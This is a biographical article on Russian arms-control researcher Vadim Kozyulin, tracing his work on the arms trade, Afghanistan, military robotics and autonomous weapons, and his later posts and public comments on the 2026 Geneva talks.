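# Vadim Kozyulin's career: from the PIR Center to the Russian Diplomatic Academy

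## Education, early jobs and research on the arms trade

Vadim Kozyulin, born in 1965, is a Russian arms-control researcher. From 1994 to 2021 he worked at the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nonproliferation and international security. He then moved to the Diplomatic Academy, a Russian Foreign Ministry school that trains diplomats and does research. In the debate on military AI, journalists ask him to explain Russia's position on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In October 2026, for instance, he defended the Russian and American line in *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере*, a report by the Russian news site Lenta.ru on the latest round of negotiations.

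Those negotiations are the Geneva talks among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States concluded the treaty in October 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty states only principles. The rules are in its five protocols, two of which ban weapons and three of which limit their use. They cover weapons such as blinding lasers, incendiary devices, landmines and booby traps. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and created a group of governmental experts on the subject at their 2016 review conference, according to Lenta.ru. By then Kozyulin had been at the PIR Center for 22 years and had mostly studied older kinds of weapons, their Russian makers and their buyers, and events in the unstable countries to Russia's south.

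### From MGIMO to the PIR Center

Kozyulin graduated in 1990 from the faculty of international journalism at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), which the Foreign Ministry runs. The fullest account of his next few years is one sentence in PIR Center's *Авторы Антологии «ПИР-Центр. Избранное. 1994-2024»* (2025), a set of author biographies for the think tank's anniversary anthology. It lists work at the Soviet and then Russian Foreign Ministry and in the "exclusive information" department of the newspaper Moscow News, without dates or ranks. He was probably at the ministry when it passed from Soviet to Russian control at the end of 1991, and both jobs seem to fall between 1990 and 1994.

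In 1994 Vladimir Orlov founded the PIR Center, which he still directs. According to PIR Center's *Vladimir Orlov*, he also launched Nuclear Control that year, the first Russian journal on nonproliferation, which became Security Index in 2007 and had Russian and English editions. Kozyulin joined the staff in 1994, and PIR Center's *Vadim Kozyulin celebrates his 61st birthday* (2026) dates his seat on the executive board to the same year. The center was best known for its work on nuclear issues, but it also had a project on conventional arms. Konstantin Makienko ran that project in 1996–97 and edited a PIR Center journal on arms exports. He then left to co-found a rival institute, the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, while Kozyulin stayed at the PIR Center.

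From 2000 to 2002, while still on the PIR Center's staff, Kozyulin took a course at the Russian Foreign Trade Academy in managing military-technical cooperation, the official Russian term for arms sales to other states and related services such as repairs and licensed production. The course began in the year the Russian government cut its arms-trading companies from three to one, as the trade was becoming a state monopoly.

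Kozyulin holds the degree of Candidate of Political Sciences, the lower of Russia's two research degrees (the higher is Doctor of Sciences). English-language pages usually call it a PhD, as *Vadim Kozyulin* in the online magazine Modern Diplomacy does. His published profiles give neither the year nor the subject of his dissertation. He is also a professor of the Academy of Military Science, a learned society of Russian military scholars. The title marks standing in that society rather than a university chair. The author note in Modern Diplomacy lists both titles alongside a PIR Center post, so he had them before he left the center in 2021.

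Kozyulin's posts during his first two decades at the PIR Center are poorly documented, and the center's own profiles list no titles for the years before 2014. He signed papers as a senior researcher in February 2014 and January 2016. By early 2019 he was director of the center's Asian Security Project. *Vadim Kozyulin*, a one-line profile at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists that project alongside one on emerging technologies.

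PIR Center's *Kozyulin, Vadim B* lists military-technical cooperation, the illicit arms trade, Central Asia and Afghanistan among his interests, along with later ones in AI and new weapons. An arms-trade researcher pieces together who bought what, at what price, and whether it arrived and worked. Much of this is secret in Russia, so researchers usually compare official statements with the trade press and with the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report the tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons they have sold or bought. The illicit trade leaves even fewer records because it involves weapons, often small arms, that slip out of legal control. Kozyulin wrote about it in "The Future of the Illicit Arms Trade", an article that appears without a date on *Vadim Kozyulin*, his author page at the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank.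 Central Asia belonged to the same field because it had porous borders, drug routes out of Afghanistan and armies that Russia supplied.

### Feet of Clay

The most detailed of Kozyulin's arms-trade writings that PIR Center still lists is "Russia's Defense Industry: Feet of Clay", an article he wrote with Natalia Kalinina. Kalinina and Kozyulin (2010) argued that Russia's weapons makers had lived off exports since the Soviet collapse and that this income was now drying up. Kalinina knew the subject from her work in government, as an aide to the prime minister in 2003–04 and then as a deputy head of inspection at the Accounts Chamber, which audits public spending.

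In 1992, state orders to Russian arms factories stopped almost overnight, and output fell by 70 to 80 percent. The government told the factories to make consumer goods, and missile plants tried making teapots and garden tools that few people wanted. Exports kept the surviving factories in business. At first Russia reserved its best weapons for its own army, but it gradually dropped that restriction. Some firms began to use foreign customers' money to develop new weapons, many of which Russian soldiers would never receive.

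Customers bought Russian arms partly for their price, which had once been 30 to 40 percent lower than that of Western arms with similar performance. But Kalinina and Kozyulin attributed much of the demand to Western sanctions. The United States and Europe refused to sell weapons to China, Iran, Venezuela, Syria and other countries, which left Russia with almost no competitors in markets that bought more than half of its arms exports. In December 2006 the UN General Assembly voted, with 153 states in favour, to begin work on an arms trade treaty. Kalinina and Kozyulin thought that limits on sales to human-rights violators might affect half of Russia's customers, and they expected that Russia would soon have to oppose the treaty openly. Russia abstained when the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, and it has not joined since.

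The article lists contracts that went wrong even in sheltered markets. In 2008 Algeria returned 15 MiG-29 fighters, complaining of second-hand and low-quality parts. The price of refitting the aircraft carrier Admiral Gorshkov for India rose from $1.5 billion to $2.9 billion, and delivery slipped from 2008 to 2012. A $1 billion order from China for 38 transport and tanker aircraft was close to collapse. Foreign buyers made 1,586 complaints about Russian equipment in 2006 alone, 646 of them about air defence systems. China had stopped buying kits midway through a contract to assemble 200 Su-27 fighters under licence, and in 2007 it showed its own fighter, which experts recognised as a copy.

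Kalinina and Kozyulin were equally critical of the government's remedy, centralisation. By January 2007 only Rosoboroneksport, the state arms trader, could sign new export contracts for finished weapons. Defenders of the monopoly credited it with rising sales, but Kalinina and Kozyulin replied that sales had already climbed from $2.4 billion in 1998 to $4 billion in 2000, when three state traders were still competing. Rosoboroneksport's managers then ran Rostekhnologii, a state corporation that absorbed some 340 defence companies. Kalinina and Kozyulin argued that selling weapons in markets without rivals had poorly prepared them to run the factories that make them.

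The underlying problem was decay in the factories. Up to three-quarters of production capacity needed replacing, but the industry was replacing only about one percent of it a year, when it should have replaced at least eight to ten percent. At one design bureau outside Moscow, the average designer was 67 years old. Contractors described rigged tenders and kickbacks, and the price of a tank for the Russian army rose from 42 million rubles in late 2006 to 58 million in January 2007.

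The article's solution was for the Russian army to become the industry's main customer again. Its figures suggest this was already happening. In the table below, the last column is the fourth column divided by the third.

| Year | Arms exports, billion dollars | Arms exports, billion rubles | Weapons purchases for Russian forces, billion rubles | Purchases as a share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
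| 2000 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 19.5 | 19% |
| 2004 | 5.9 | 168.7 | 121.9 | 72% |
| 2006 | 6.5 | 175.8 | 116.1 | 66% |
| 2007 | 7.4 | 191.3 | 143.1 | 75% |
| 2008 | 8.4 | 207.5 | 225.5 | 109% |

The article gives 92 percent for 2008, apparently because someone divided the two numbers the wrong way round. By the corrected figure, the state had overtaken foreign buyers a year earlier than Kalinina and Kozyulin thought. Its higher spending did not buy many more weapons, though. In 2007 Russia bought 2 combat aircraft for itself and exported 40.

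Other numbers in the article are also questionable. It says Russia's share of world arms exports shrank by a factor of 30 between 1990 and 2008, but the percentages behind that claim are for high-tech exports in general. A few pages later, it puts Russia's share of the world arms market in 2008 at 5.95 percent. It gives the value of new contracts for 2006 as $14.43 billion in one passage and $17.8 billion in another because the figures come from two trade journals, though both show contracts falling by half the next year. The point about inflation is better supported. Exports in rubles grew by about 9.5 percent a year from 1999 to 2008, while prices rose by 10 percent or more a year, so the industry was earning no more in real terms.

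The article's forecast was too gloomy. It cited experts who thought Russia could hope for only five or six billion dollars a year from arms exports, less than it was already earning. Russian officials later reported about $15 billion a year for most of the 2010s. These figures suggest that foreign demand was stronger than the article predicted, though they don't refute its complaints about ageing plant and staff, since exports could hide those problems for a while.

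In one passage, Kalinina and Kozyulin discuss the Defence Ministry's recent purchase of Israeli drones, the first time it had bought a complete foreign weapons system rather than a component. Soviet factories had built hundreds of drones in the early 1980s, but in 2002 the ministry moved army aviation into the air force. The soldiers who had most use for drones lost the specialists who could order them, and air force commanders saw little point in a plane without a pilot. Almost a dozen Russian companies were developing their own drones at the time. Kalinina and Kozyulin saw the purchase as a symbol of an industry and an army that no longer understood each other. Kozyulin returned to unmanned weapons in 2016, in an article on military robotics.

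### Afghanistan and the Taliban

His writing on Afghanistan is closer in tone to a political briefing. Several of the pieces were political briefings that appeared in Russia Confidential, a monthly bulletin for paying members of the Trialogue Club, which Orlov founded in 1993.

The earliest relevant paper, Kozyulin's journal article *Afghanistan-2014 and the Taliban with Its Head Held Proud but Low* (2013), was about the approaching end of NATO's combat mission. The Afghan state could not fund itself, and the United States was spending about $115 billion a year in a country whose economy produced $18 billion. Kozyulin nonetheless thought the government would probably hold, because it would have American air power and reconnaissance, while the Taliban had no armour or artillery and no state would dare to back them openly. He expected the country to become "a huge testing range" for drones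 and other new weapons. His forecast depended on the Americans staying in some form. When they left in 2021, the Afghan army collapsed, and the Taliban took Kabul that August.

He was less hopeful a year later. In *The Terrorist International*, Kozyulin (2014) still expected American air cover to keep an Afghan president in office, but argued that the West had lost the larger war, against radical Islamism as an idea. Part of his evidence was that a secret American database of potential terrorists had grown from 540,000 names to 875,000 in five years. That growth may only reflect more thorough record-keeping. His country-by-country survey of al-Qaeda's branches, from Mali to Kazakhstan, is stronger evidence.

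By January 2016 the Taliban had become possible partners for Moscow. Russia's envoy for Afghanistan, Zamir Kabulov, had disclosed contacts with them, and Kozyulin (2016) tried to explain the change in *The Enemy of My Enemy*. He wrote that disorder in Afghanistan had largely suited Russia. It held up pipelines and trade routes that might have drawn Central Asia out of Russia's orbit, and it kept Russia's allies in the region close, all at American expense. The arrival of Islamic State changed this. Kabulov put its strength in Afghanistan at 3,500 fighters, and Russia's security service counted 2,900 Russian citizens among its supporters. The Taliban were fighting the same enemy and wanted nothing outside their own country.

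Kozyulin continued his regional research after turning to robotics. In *Afghanistan*, a bulletin with a 2018 issue number, Kozyulin (2019) described the American mission as deadlocked. The Taliban were active in 70 percent of the country's districts, and their yearly income had grown from about $400 million in 2011 to as much as $1.5 billion. More than 20 governments were talking to the Taliban, although six years earlier he had expected every state to shun them. He favoured a settlement among Afghanistan's neighbours and considered the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include Russia, China, India and Pakistan, the most suitable venue.

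The bulletin is more favorable to the Russian state than "Feet of Clay" was. Kozyulin writes that Washington wanted a puppet in Kabul, whereas Moscow's plan "genuinely prioritizes the interests of the people of Afghanistan". A few paragraphs earlier, however, he repeats his old point that the Kremlin was "not entirely unhappy" with the country's disorder.

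## The turn to military robots and artificial intelligence

The earliest article on military robots in PIR Center's list of Kozyulin's publications appeared in July 2016 in Russia Confidential, the bulletin that carried his briefings on the Taliban. He had given a talk on the subject that March at a Red Cross meeting in Switzerland, and "Feet of Clay" had included a passage on drones six years earlier.

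His published profiles do not explain why he changed subject, so any explanation is an inference from his writing. His work on the arms trade probably led him to military robots. He had written that the Russian arms industry could not supply its own army with drones, and in late 2015 the Defence Ministry adopted new plans to catch up in robotics. Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for almost two years by then, and few Russian civilians were writing about them. The work was also similar to his earlier research, since both involved finding out who was building what, and for how much money, in a secretive field.

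### An undeclared competition

Kozyulin (2016) argued in *Military Robotics in the United States, China and Russia* that a robotic arms race had already begun, although the public saw little of it beyond drone light shows. The table gives the main points of his 2016 comparison.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military research spending per year | About $70 billion | About $10 billion | Secret; Western estimates of $4–5 billion |
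| Underwater gliders | A glider able to cross oceans, in development | Several models of 70 to 200 kg | Several developers, building on Soviet work |
| Unmanned ships | Sea Hunter, about to start tests | Remote-controlled boats; 15 research teams | About a dozen small boats, mostly remote-controlled |
| Unmanned combat aircraft | X-47B, able to refuel in the air | A family of aircraft similar to American ones | None |

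Much of the article is about cost. An underwater glider has almost no running expenses because it moves by changing its buoyancy, so that it sinks and rises while its wings turn the motion into forward travel. One battery lasts more than a month. A navy could afford dozens or hundreds of them to look for mines and submarines. (Kozyulin gives the Chinese gliders a speed of four knots and a range of 1,000 kilometres in 30 days, but that distance works out at less than one knot.)

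Sea Hunter, a 140-ton uncrewed American ship, was meant to follow enemy submarines. Kozyulin put its running costs at $15,000 to $20,000 a day, against $700,000 for a destroyer, so a navy could run at least 35 of them for the same money. The comparison overstates the ship's advantage, since a destroyer does many other jobs. Kozyulin expected the US Navy to receive a first group of these ships in 2018, but that year the navy's research office took over only the single prototype, and a second ship followed in 2021.

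He described two ways of fighting with such machines. In a swarm, many cheap drones coordinate among themselves, so the enemy has no command post to destroy. In "centaur" warfare, a machine sorts the data and proposes options, and a person chooses among them. Both fitted the Pentagon's "third offset strategy", a plan to make up for rivals' greater numbers with better technology, as the United States had done with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided weapons.

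Kozyulin thought the American lead looked unassailable, with China close behind. He dated Russia's entry into the race to September 2015, when the Defence Ministry adopted a classified programme called "Robotization 2025". He considered electronic warfare Russia's best asset because robots depend on electronics that an enemy can jam. The war in Ukraine supported this view, as jamming became one of the main defences against drones. Both armies responded with drones guided by fibre-optic cable and drones that can steer themselves to the target.

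Kozyulin ends the article with a complaint about the Geneva talks. He wrote that the United States, secure in its lead, wanted to treat "killer robots" as a purely humanitarian question and would accept a rule against machines firing without a human decision. He argued that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already covered the humanitarian side and that governments should pay more attention to the arms race and the balance of power. He overstated American willingness to accept new rules. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a person's approval of each shot, and the United States has opposed a new treaty.

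### Russia's own robots

Kozyulin's talk in March had dealt with Russia alone. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the International Committee of the Red Cross's report on the meeting, includes his summary. He began by noting that the Russian Defence Ministry's online encyclopaedia had no entry for autonomous weapons but did have one for "combat robot", which it defined as a device with humanlike behaviour that does some or all of a soldier's work in a combat mission. The encyclopaedia divided robots into three generations. The first followed a program or remote control in orderly surroundings, the second used sensors to adapt to unfamiliar ones, and the third had elements of artificial intelligence and existed only in laboratories.

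Kozyulin assumed that the Russian military would count only the third generation as autonomous weapons. The military regarded guided missiles, torpedoes and the systems that protect tanks from incoming fire as merely "automatic", no matter how little they relied on a human operator.

In a background paper in the same Red Cross report, the test is instead whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Its examples include Arena, a Russian system that uses radar to pick out projectiles flying towards an armoured vehicle and fires rockets at them. Russia already had weapons that met the Red Cross's test, but none that met the definition Kozyulin described. A ban on autonomous weapons under that definition would not have affected its existing arsenal.

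He was also more sceptical about Russian robotics than much of the foreign press. In 2014 Popular Mechanics wrote that Russia's leaders wanted to make the country "a robot superpower". Kozyulin pointed out that the American Predator drone first launched missiles in 2001, while Russia still had no armed drones in 2016, which put its designers about 15 years behind. The number of Russian military drones grew from 180 in 2011 to 1,780 in 2016, but they were used for reconnaissance and similar work. The army's two ground robots, from 2003 and 2004, were used to look for radiation and chemical contamination.

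Armed robots were still in testing. Platforma-M, a tracked vehicle with Kalashnikov rifles and grenade launchers, was taking part in marines' anti-terrorist drills. The larger Uran-9 could give fire support to troops. The related Uran-6 cleared mines, but it was not reliable enough, so human sappers still went over the ground afterwards. Kozyulin concluded that the army had only remote-controlled robots, though new software could make them more autonomous later. His caution proved justified in 2018, when Russian military researchers reported that the Uran-9 had repeatedly lost contact with its operators during trials in Syria.

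Russia adopted a robotics programme in 2000 that produced some prototypes and then stalled for lack of funds. The 2015 plans were a second attempt, and Kozyulin took their late date as proof that Russia was near "the beginning of the road".

He ended the talk by warning that robots might cause accidents in the air or at sea, especially if someone jammed or hijacked their communications, and might set off an arms race. His most interesting argument was a comparison with the late nineteenth century, when European generals admired railways and mobilisation plans because they could bring masses of soldiers to the front quickly. Once mobilisation started, he argued, nobody could reverse it, and war followed. (The printed summary names the Second World War, evidently a slip for the First.) Historians disagree about how much railway timetables mattered in 1914, but most of Kozyulin's later work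 on AI returns to the worry that machinery can move too fast for politicians to stop it.

The PIR Center also took up the subject, holding a conference on emerging technologies in Moscow in September 2016. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch spoke there as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 60 non-governmental organisations. In *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, Wareham (2016) argued for a treaty banning weapons outside meaningful human control. She said states could settle the exact definition at the end of negotiations, as they had in earlier treaties. She also criticised Russia, which had called the creation of a formal expert group "premature" that August, when more than thirty states supported it.

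### Three groups of threats

Kozyulin gave his fullest account of the risks in *Three Groups of Threats from Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article for the Russian International Affairs Council. He wrote it in autumn 2018, between the August round of the Geneva talks and the November meeting of the treaty's parties.

The first group of threats comes from taking people out of the decision to use force. Campaigners doubt that a machine could obey the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell civilians from soldiers and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They add that a machine lacks the pity that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting. It is also hard to say who would be to blame if an autonomous drone destroyed an ambulance that it had classified as an army truck. The commander who launched it would not have chosen the target, and the programmer might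 have written the code years earlier for a different war.

Kozyulin reported these objections at length but wrote that existing law already contains "an exhaustive list of rules and restrictions in warfare". He cited Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be legal, and the Martens Clause of 1899, under which the laws of humanity and the public conscience still apply where no specific rule does. The weak point of Article 36 is that each government does its own checking. Kozyulin acknowledged that experts wanted more detailed rules because they feared governments would interpret the existing ones in their own favour. He did not answer them directly, but pointed to ten possible principles that the Geneva talks had approved in August 2018. One of them was that a human always remains responsible for the use of such systems. He has held that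 view since, and PIR Center (2026) quotes him as saying that responsibility for killing with these systems "lies solely with humans".

The second group concerns strategic stability, meaning that no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Suppose two rivals have 100 nuclear missiles each. If either attacks, enough of the other's missiles will survive to destroy the attacker's cities, so both hold back. Then suppose one side finds a way to destroy 90 of the other's missiles on the ground and shoot down the remaining ten in flight. It could attack without retaliation, and might be tempted to in a crisis. The weaker side knows this, so it has a reason to launch its missiles before it loses them. The danger therefore grows on both sides, even if the stronger one never intended to attack.

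Kozyulin took his definition of strategic stability from a joint declaration that the Soviet Union and the United States made at their Washington summit in June 1990. He said the two governments had distinguished crisis stability, in which neither side has a serious incentive to strike first even in a crisis, from arms race stability, which depends on whether either side has an incentive to build up its forces. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019) uses a broader definition that also covers attempts to undermine a nuclear deterrent with conventional or cyber weapons. Kozyulin's examples fit only the broader definition. One is the American idea of disabling enemy missiles before launch by cyberattack or electronic interference, which could remove a country's ability to retaliate without causing an explosion.

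Several of his other examples have little to do with autonomous weapons. The B61-12, for instance, is a nuclear bomb with an adjustable yield and a guided tail. Kozyulin worried that accurate, less powerful bombs make nuclear weapons more usable on the battlefield. This is a serious argument, but it concerns accuracy and yield rather than autonomy. His selection is also one-sided. Nearly all the destabilising programmes he names are American and none are Russian, even though President Vladimir Putin had presented new Russian nuclear weapons to parliament that March. Saalman's volume treats Russia's planned nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, as a possible cause of escalation.

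The third group comes from speed. Modern armies collect more data than their staffs can read, and fast weapons leave commanders less time to respond. Armies therefore hand the analysis to machines, and later some of the planning too. Kozyulin's examples are again American. Project Maven used AI to process surveillance data. COMPASS was a programme to work out an adversary's intentions in the "grey zone" between ordinary rivalry and war. Diamond Shield, an air and missile defence system from the arms maker Lockheed Martin, was meant to send each commander only the data they needed.

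Kozyulin feared that people would end up with "just one button to press" to approve a decision a machine had already made. They would have no time to check its reasoning, which neural networks could not explain in human language. This part of the article has held up best because it does not depend on a robot that chooses its own victims; even a general who formally approves every strike may have little control over the outcome. Saalman describes the same mechanism and also calls it "strategic time pressure".

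Kozyulin also allowed for an opposite effect. Satellites, social networks and international business had made the world more transparent, and a huge number of sensors could warn of a threat before it materialised. He did not say which effect would be stronger.

### Hypersonic weapons and missile defence

In *The Global Hypersonic Race*, written for the same council in 2019, Kozyulin applied the idea of strategic stability to a weapon in which Russia had taken the lead. In a speech in March 2018, Putin had introduced Avangard, a glide vehicle carried to the edge of space by a ballistic missile, and Kinzhal, an air-launched missile. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Many ballistic missiles are as fast, but a hypersonic weapon also manoeuvres in the atmosphere, so the defender cannot calculate where it will land. Ground radars also detect it later because it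 flies lower.

Kozyulin argued that Avangard changed little between Russia and the United States, even though its qualities would suit a surprise attack. American missile defences already could not stop a large Russian attack with ordinary ballistic missiles, so a missile they could not intercept gave Russia no important new ability. The United States could also still strike back. He attributed this reasoning to American experts and agreed with it.

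He saw more danger for countries without large nuclear arsenals. Most hypersonic weapons then had a range of around 1,000 kilometres, he wrote, enough to reach a neighbour's main bases. A sudden strike could disarm a neighbour that has few important weapons and keeps them within range. Secrecy makes this worse, since a government that can only guess at its rival's capabilities may attack first.

Kozyulin also expected an arms race in defences. He claimed that the power of military lasers was growing tenfold every three years, and that within five years the Pentagon might be confident of building lasers able to shoot down hypersonic weapons. He expected it to put them in orbit after that. No country had such a laser in service by 2024. He also reported that the Pentagon's spending on hypersonic projects rose from $201 million in 2018 to $278 million in 2019.

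The article is more open about technical problems than most writing on the subject. Air friction surrounds the vehicle with hot ionised gas, which blocks radio signals and makes the vehicle hard to steer. Kozyulin thought it would typically miss by 30 to 50 metres, too far to destroy many targets without a nuclear warhead. He was also unsure of Russia's lead and wrote that the United States might be ahead in some types of engine.

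His companion piece, "The U.S. on the Way to Strategic Invulnerability", looks at the problem from the Russian side. Modern Diplomacy, which republished both articles, introduces it by claiming that American weapons and strategies recreate the threats the Soviet Union associated with President Ronald Reagan. This almost certainly refers to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In the example of the 100 missiles, the ability to shoot down the last ten makes a first strike attractive. Russian strategists therefore treat an American shield as an offensive threat, although Americans usually describe missile defence as protection and no existing system comes close to stopping Russia's whole arsenal.

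### Project director and panel member

Kozyulin signed the 2016 article on robotics as a senior researcher. By May 2019, according to SIPRI, he was director of both the PIR Center's Emerging Technologies and Global Security Project and its Asian Security Project. The profiles do not include start dates for either appointment.

He also took part in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, according to PIR Center. The panel, a group of researchers from several countries, began work in 2017 to give the diplomats in Geneva independent advice. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a Berlin think tank, coordinated it with money from the German foreign ministry. The panel recommended that states agree on what human control over weapons requires, rather than try to define a class of forbidden machines. That implies more detailed rules than Kozyulin's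 2018 article seemed to think necessary. The panel issued its reports collectively, so his own share is hard to identify.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and two American think tanks, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, commissioned papers on military AI from an American, a Chinese and a Russian author. Kozyulin wrote the Russian paper, "Militarization of AI". The political scientist Jennifer Spindel summarises all three in the UN office's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to Spindel, Kozyulin stressed that commercial companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had created most AI tools and then offered them to the military. By contrast, the state was, or wanted to be, the main customer of the Soviet and Russian arms industry he had written about earlier.

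He also warned of "hyperwar", in which machines act faster than people can decide. Spindel illustrates the danger with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American leaders had time to change their minds about an attack. Automated systems with advance permission to respond would not reconsider in that way. The American author, Paul Scharre, and the Chinese author shared this concern, but they wrote more about intelligence and data analysis, while Kozyulin paid more attention to combat robots. He again used the Russian Defence Ministry's definition of these robots.

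That November the PIR Center published his Russian-language report "Military Aspects of AI: Threats and a New Arms Race". In the announcement by PIR Center (2019), Kozyulin says that a country must catch up with the leaders in military technology or risk "falling behind forever". He was explaining why arms races happen, but governments use the same argument to justify joining one. He also thought AI might one day make strategic decisions, though no politician or officer would admit that it already did.

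By 2019 Kozyulin was becoming more pessimistic about whether people could understand these systems. In 2018 he had written that neural networks were "thus far" unable to explain themselves. On 31 May 2019 he went over the three groups of threats again at a Moscow seminar. PIR Center's announcement, *Autonomous Systems At The Battlefield* (2019), quotes him as saying that neural networks would probably never learn to explain themselves. The PIR Center held the seminar with the Institute for Contemporary International Studies at the Diplomatic Academy, where he went to work two years later.

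## Posts and public statements at the Diplomatic Academy

Kozyulin changed employers in 2021, probably by the end of July. The PIR Center's profiles give only the year, but the Diplomatic Academy's handbook for a course he coordinated, *Лаборатория аналитики* (2021), reprints a call for applications with a deadline of 31 July 2021. Applicants had to write to Kozyulin at an Academy e-mail address. None of his profiles gives a reason for the move.

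His new employer was closer to the government than the privately run PIR Center. According to the Russian Diplomatic Academy's *History*, the Soviet foreign ministry set up the school in 1934 to train embassy secretaries and vice-consuls, and since 1975 its researchers have also written reference and analytical papers for the ministry. More than 700 of its graduates have become ambassadors.

By September 2021 Kozyulin headed the Center for Global Studies and International Relations at the Institute for Contemporary International Studies (ICIS), the Academy's research institute. By 27 May 2022 he was the center's chief researcher, according to the Russian Diplomatic Academy's news item *V. Kozyulin, Chief Researcher of the Center for Global Studies* (2022). A PIR Center profile marked December 2023 still lists him as head, but it was probably out of date; one marked November 2024 lists him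 as chief researcher. Chief researcher is the top research grade in Russian institutes and doesn't involve running a department. The reason for the change is undocumented.

### The Analytics Laboratory

The best-documented part of his work at the Academy is the Analytics Laboratory, an online course for young specialists in international relations. The first intake had 22 participants and ran from 7 September to 9 November 2021. Oleg Karpovich, the director of ICIS, led the project, and Kozyulin coordinated it. The organisers hoped to train future recruits for the diplomatic service and offered the best participants a chance of a job at ICIS. Applicants could be no older than 35 and had to be at least master's students. Only six of those accepted lived in Moscow; the others came from as far away as Vladivostok, and two were from Crimea.

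The group met on Zoom every Tuesday afternoon. A typical session had a 45-minute lecture and a class on a research method, and then Kozyulin set the week's work. The lectures covered Iran under its new president, the Asia-Pacific region, the world economy and what government bodies want from analysts. The method classes began with how to analyze a news report and ended with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The timetable did not include weapons. Kozyulin gave no lectures, and a colleague gave the one on Afghanistan, six weeks after the Taliban took Kabul.

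Each week the organisers split the participants into two groups, which argued opposite sides of a set question in a closed Facebook group. They called this the Socratic method, though it was closer to a debating club. Defending an assigned position is good practice for anyone who will later have to explain another government's reasoning to a ministry. Russia blocked Facebook in March 2022, so any later intake would have had to debate elsewhere.

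Participants also wrote an essay of four or five pages every two weeks. They had to write a final paper of up to ten pages on a subject of interest to ICIS and the Foreign Ministry, and defend it online before the institute's academic council. The call for applications had included a promise of publication in the Academy's journals, and one of them, *IR Scientists' Herald*, devoted its fourth issue of 2021 to the laboratory.

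### Links between the two institutions

Kozyulin stayed on at the PIR Center as a consultant and kept his seat on its executive board. The November 2024 profile lists him under a programme on global and regional security. One of the laboratory's 22 participants also coordinated the PIR Center's information programme.

Orlov had worked at the Academy before Kozyulin. An undated World Economic Forum profile describes Orlov as head of the Academy's Center for Global Trends and International Organizations. It must have been written after April 2015, because it mentions that he stepped down as the PIR Center's director that month (he later returned to the post). The name of Orlov's center is similar to that of the center Kozyulin took over, and the PIR Center's 2023 profile combines the two, calling Kozyulin's the "Center for Global Studies & International Organizations". But no published source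 shows that one center grew out of the other.

The Academy has since become part of MGIMO, the university from which Kozyulin graduated in 1990. In October 2026 Lenta.ru gave his employer as the Diplomatic Academy of MGIMO, and the Academy's website supports this. The page *Sergey V. Shitkov* lists its head as first vice-rector of MGIMO and director of the Diplomatic Academy. An earlier version listed him as acting rector, a title that fits the head of a separate university. Neither version is dated. The Academy's English home page has the new name in its footer but still lists Shitkov as acting rector, next to news from February 2025, so the change probably came after that. The Academy's official history stops in 2019 and does not mention a merger.

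### Outside roles and publications

Kozyulin also sits on an expert council on international humanitarian law at the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. He thinks this law, also called the laws of war, is sufficient for autonomous weapons. He takes part in the Dartmouth dialogue, a series of unofficial meetings between Russians and Americans that began at Dartmouth College in 1960. Participants don't speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that diplomats could not raise without seeming to make an offer.

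Only an undated PIR Center profile lists his third role, as an expert with the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs this forum for governments, companies and researchers. The profiles of December 2023 and November 2024 don't mention the role, so he may have joined later.

His scholarly work since 2021 is hard to trace. The PIR Center credits him with more than 300 publications on international security, but it gave the same figure in 2023 and 2024, and its profiles list no titles from his years at the Academy. The Academy has instead publicised his broadcast appearances. The May 2022 item is about an interview with the Saudi channel Asharq News, and another covers his comments on the Russian-language channel RTVI about Kim Jong Un's September 2023 visit to Russia. His fullest recent statements on military AI are comments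 to journalists, especially those Lenta.ru published in four articles on 5 October 2026.

### The dispute over the Geneva text

Those comments responded to a Washington Post report about the Geneva talks. The group of governmental experts had met from 31 August to 4 September 2026 for the last session of a three-year cycle. On 26 September the Post reported that Russia and the United States had in effect blocked work on a binding agreement and removed passages on human control from the group's text. According to Lenta.ru, the Post wrote that the changes came so fast that smaller delegations were left dizzy. The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up the whole document until the others give way.

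Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Военный эксперт Коротченко* (2026) gives more detail from the Post's account, in which delegates removed requirements that AI systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a duty to take ethical norms into account, and a condition that a person check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, adds that other media named the Post's source as Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, the campaign Wareham had represented at the PIR Center's conference ten years earlier. Van Rooijen's organisation wants a treaty, so its account is partisan, but the Russian officials and experts who responded did not deny the cuts.

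Rossiyskaya Gazeta suggested that the edits could have been an attempt to find common terms rather than a rejection of human control, because the two sides' lawyers, about ten on each team, may understand "ethical norms" differently. The newspaper also said that the report was hard to check because American media were full of "fake news". As evidence, it cited a quarrel between President Donald Trump and several broadcasters, which has no bearing on what happened in Geneva.

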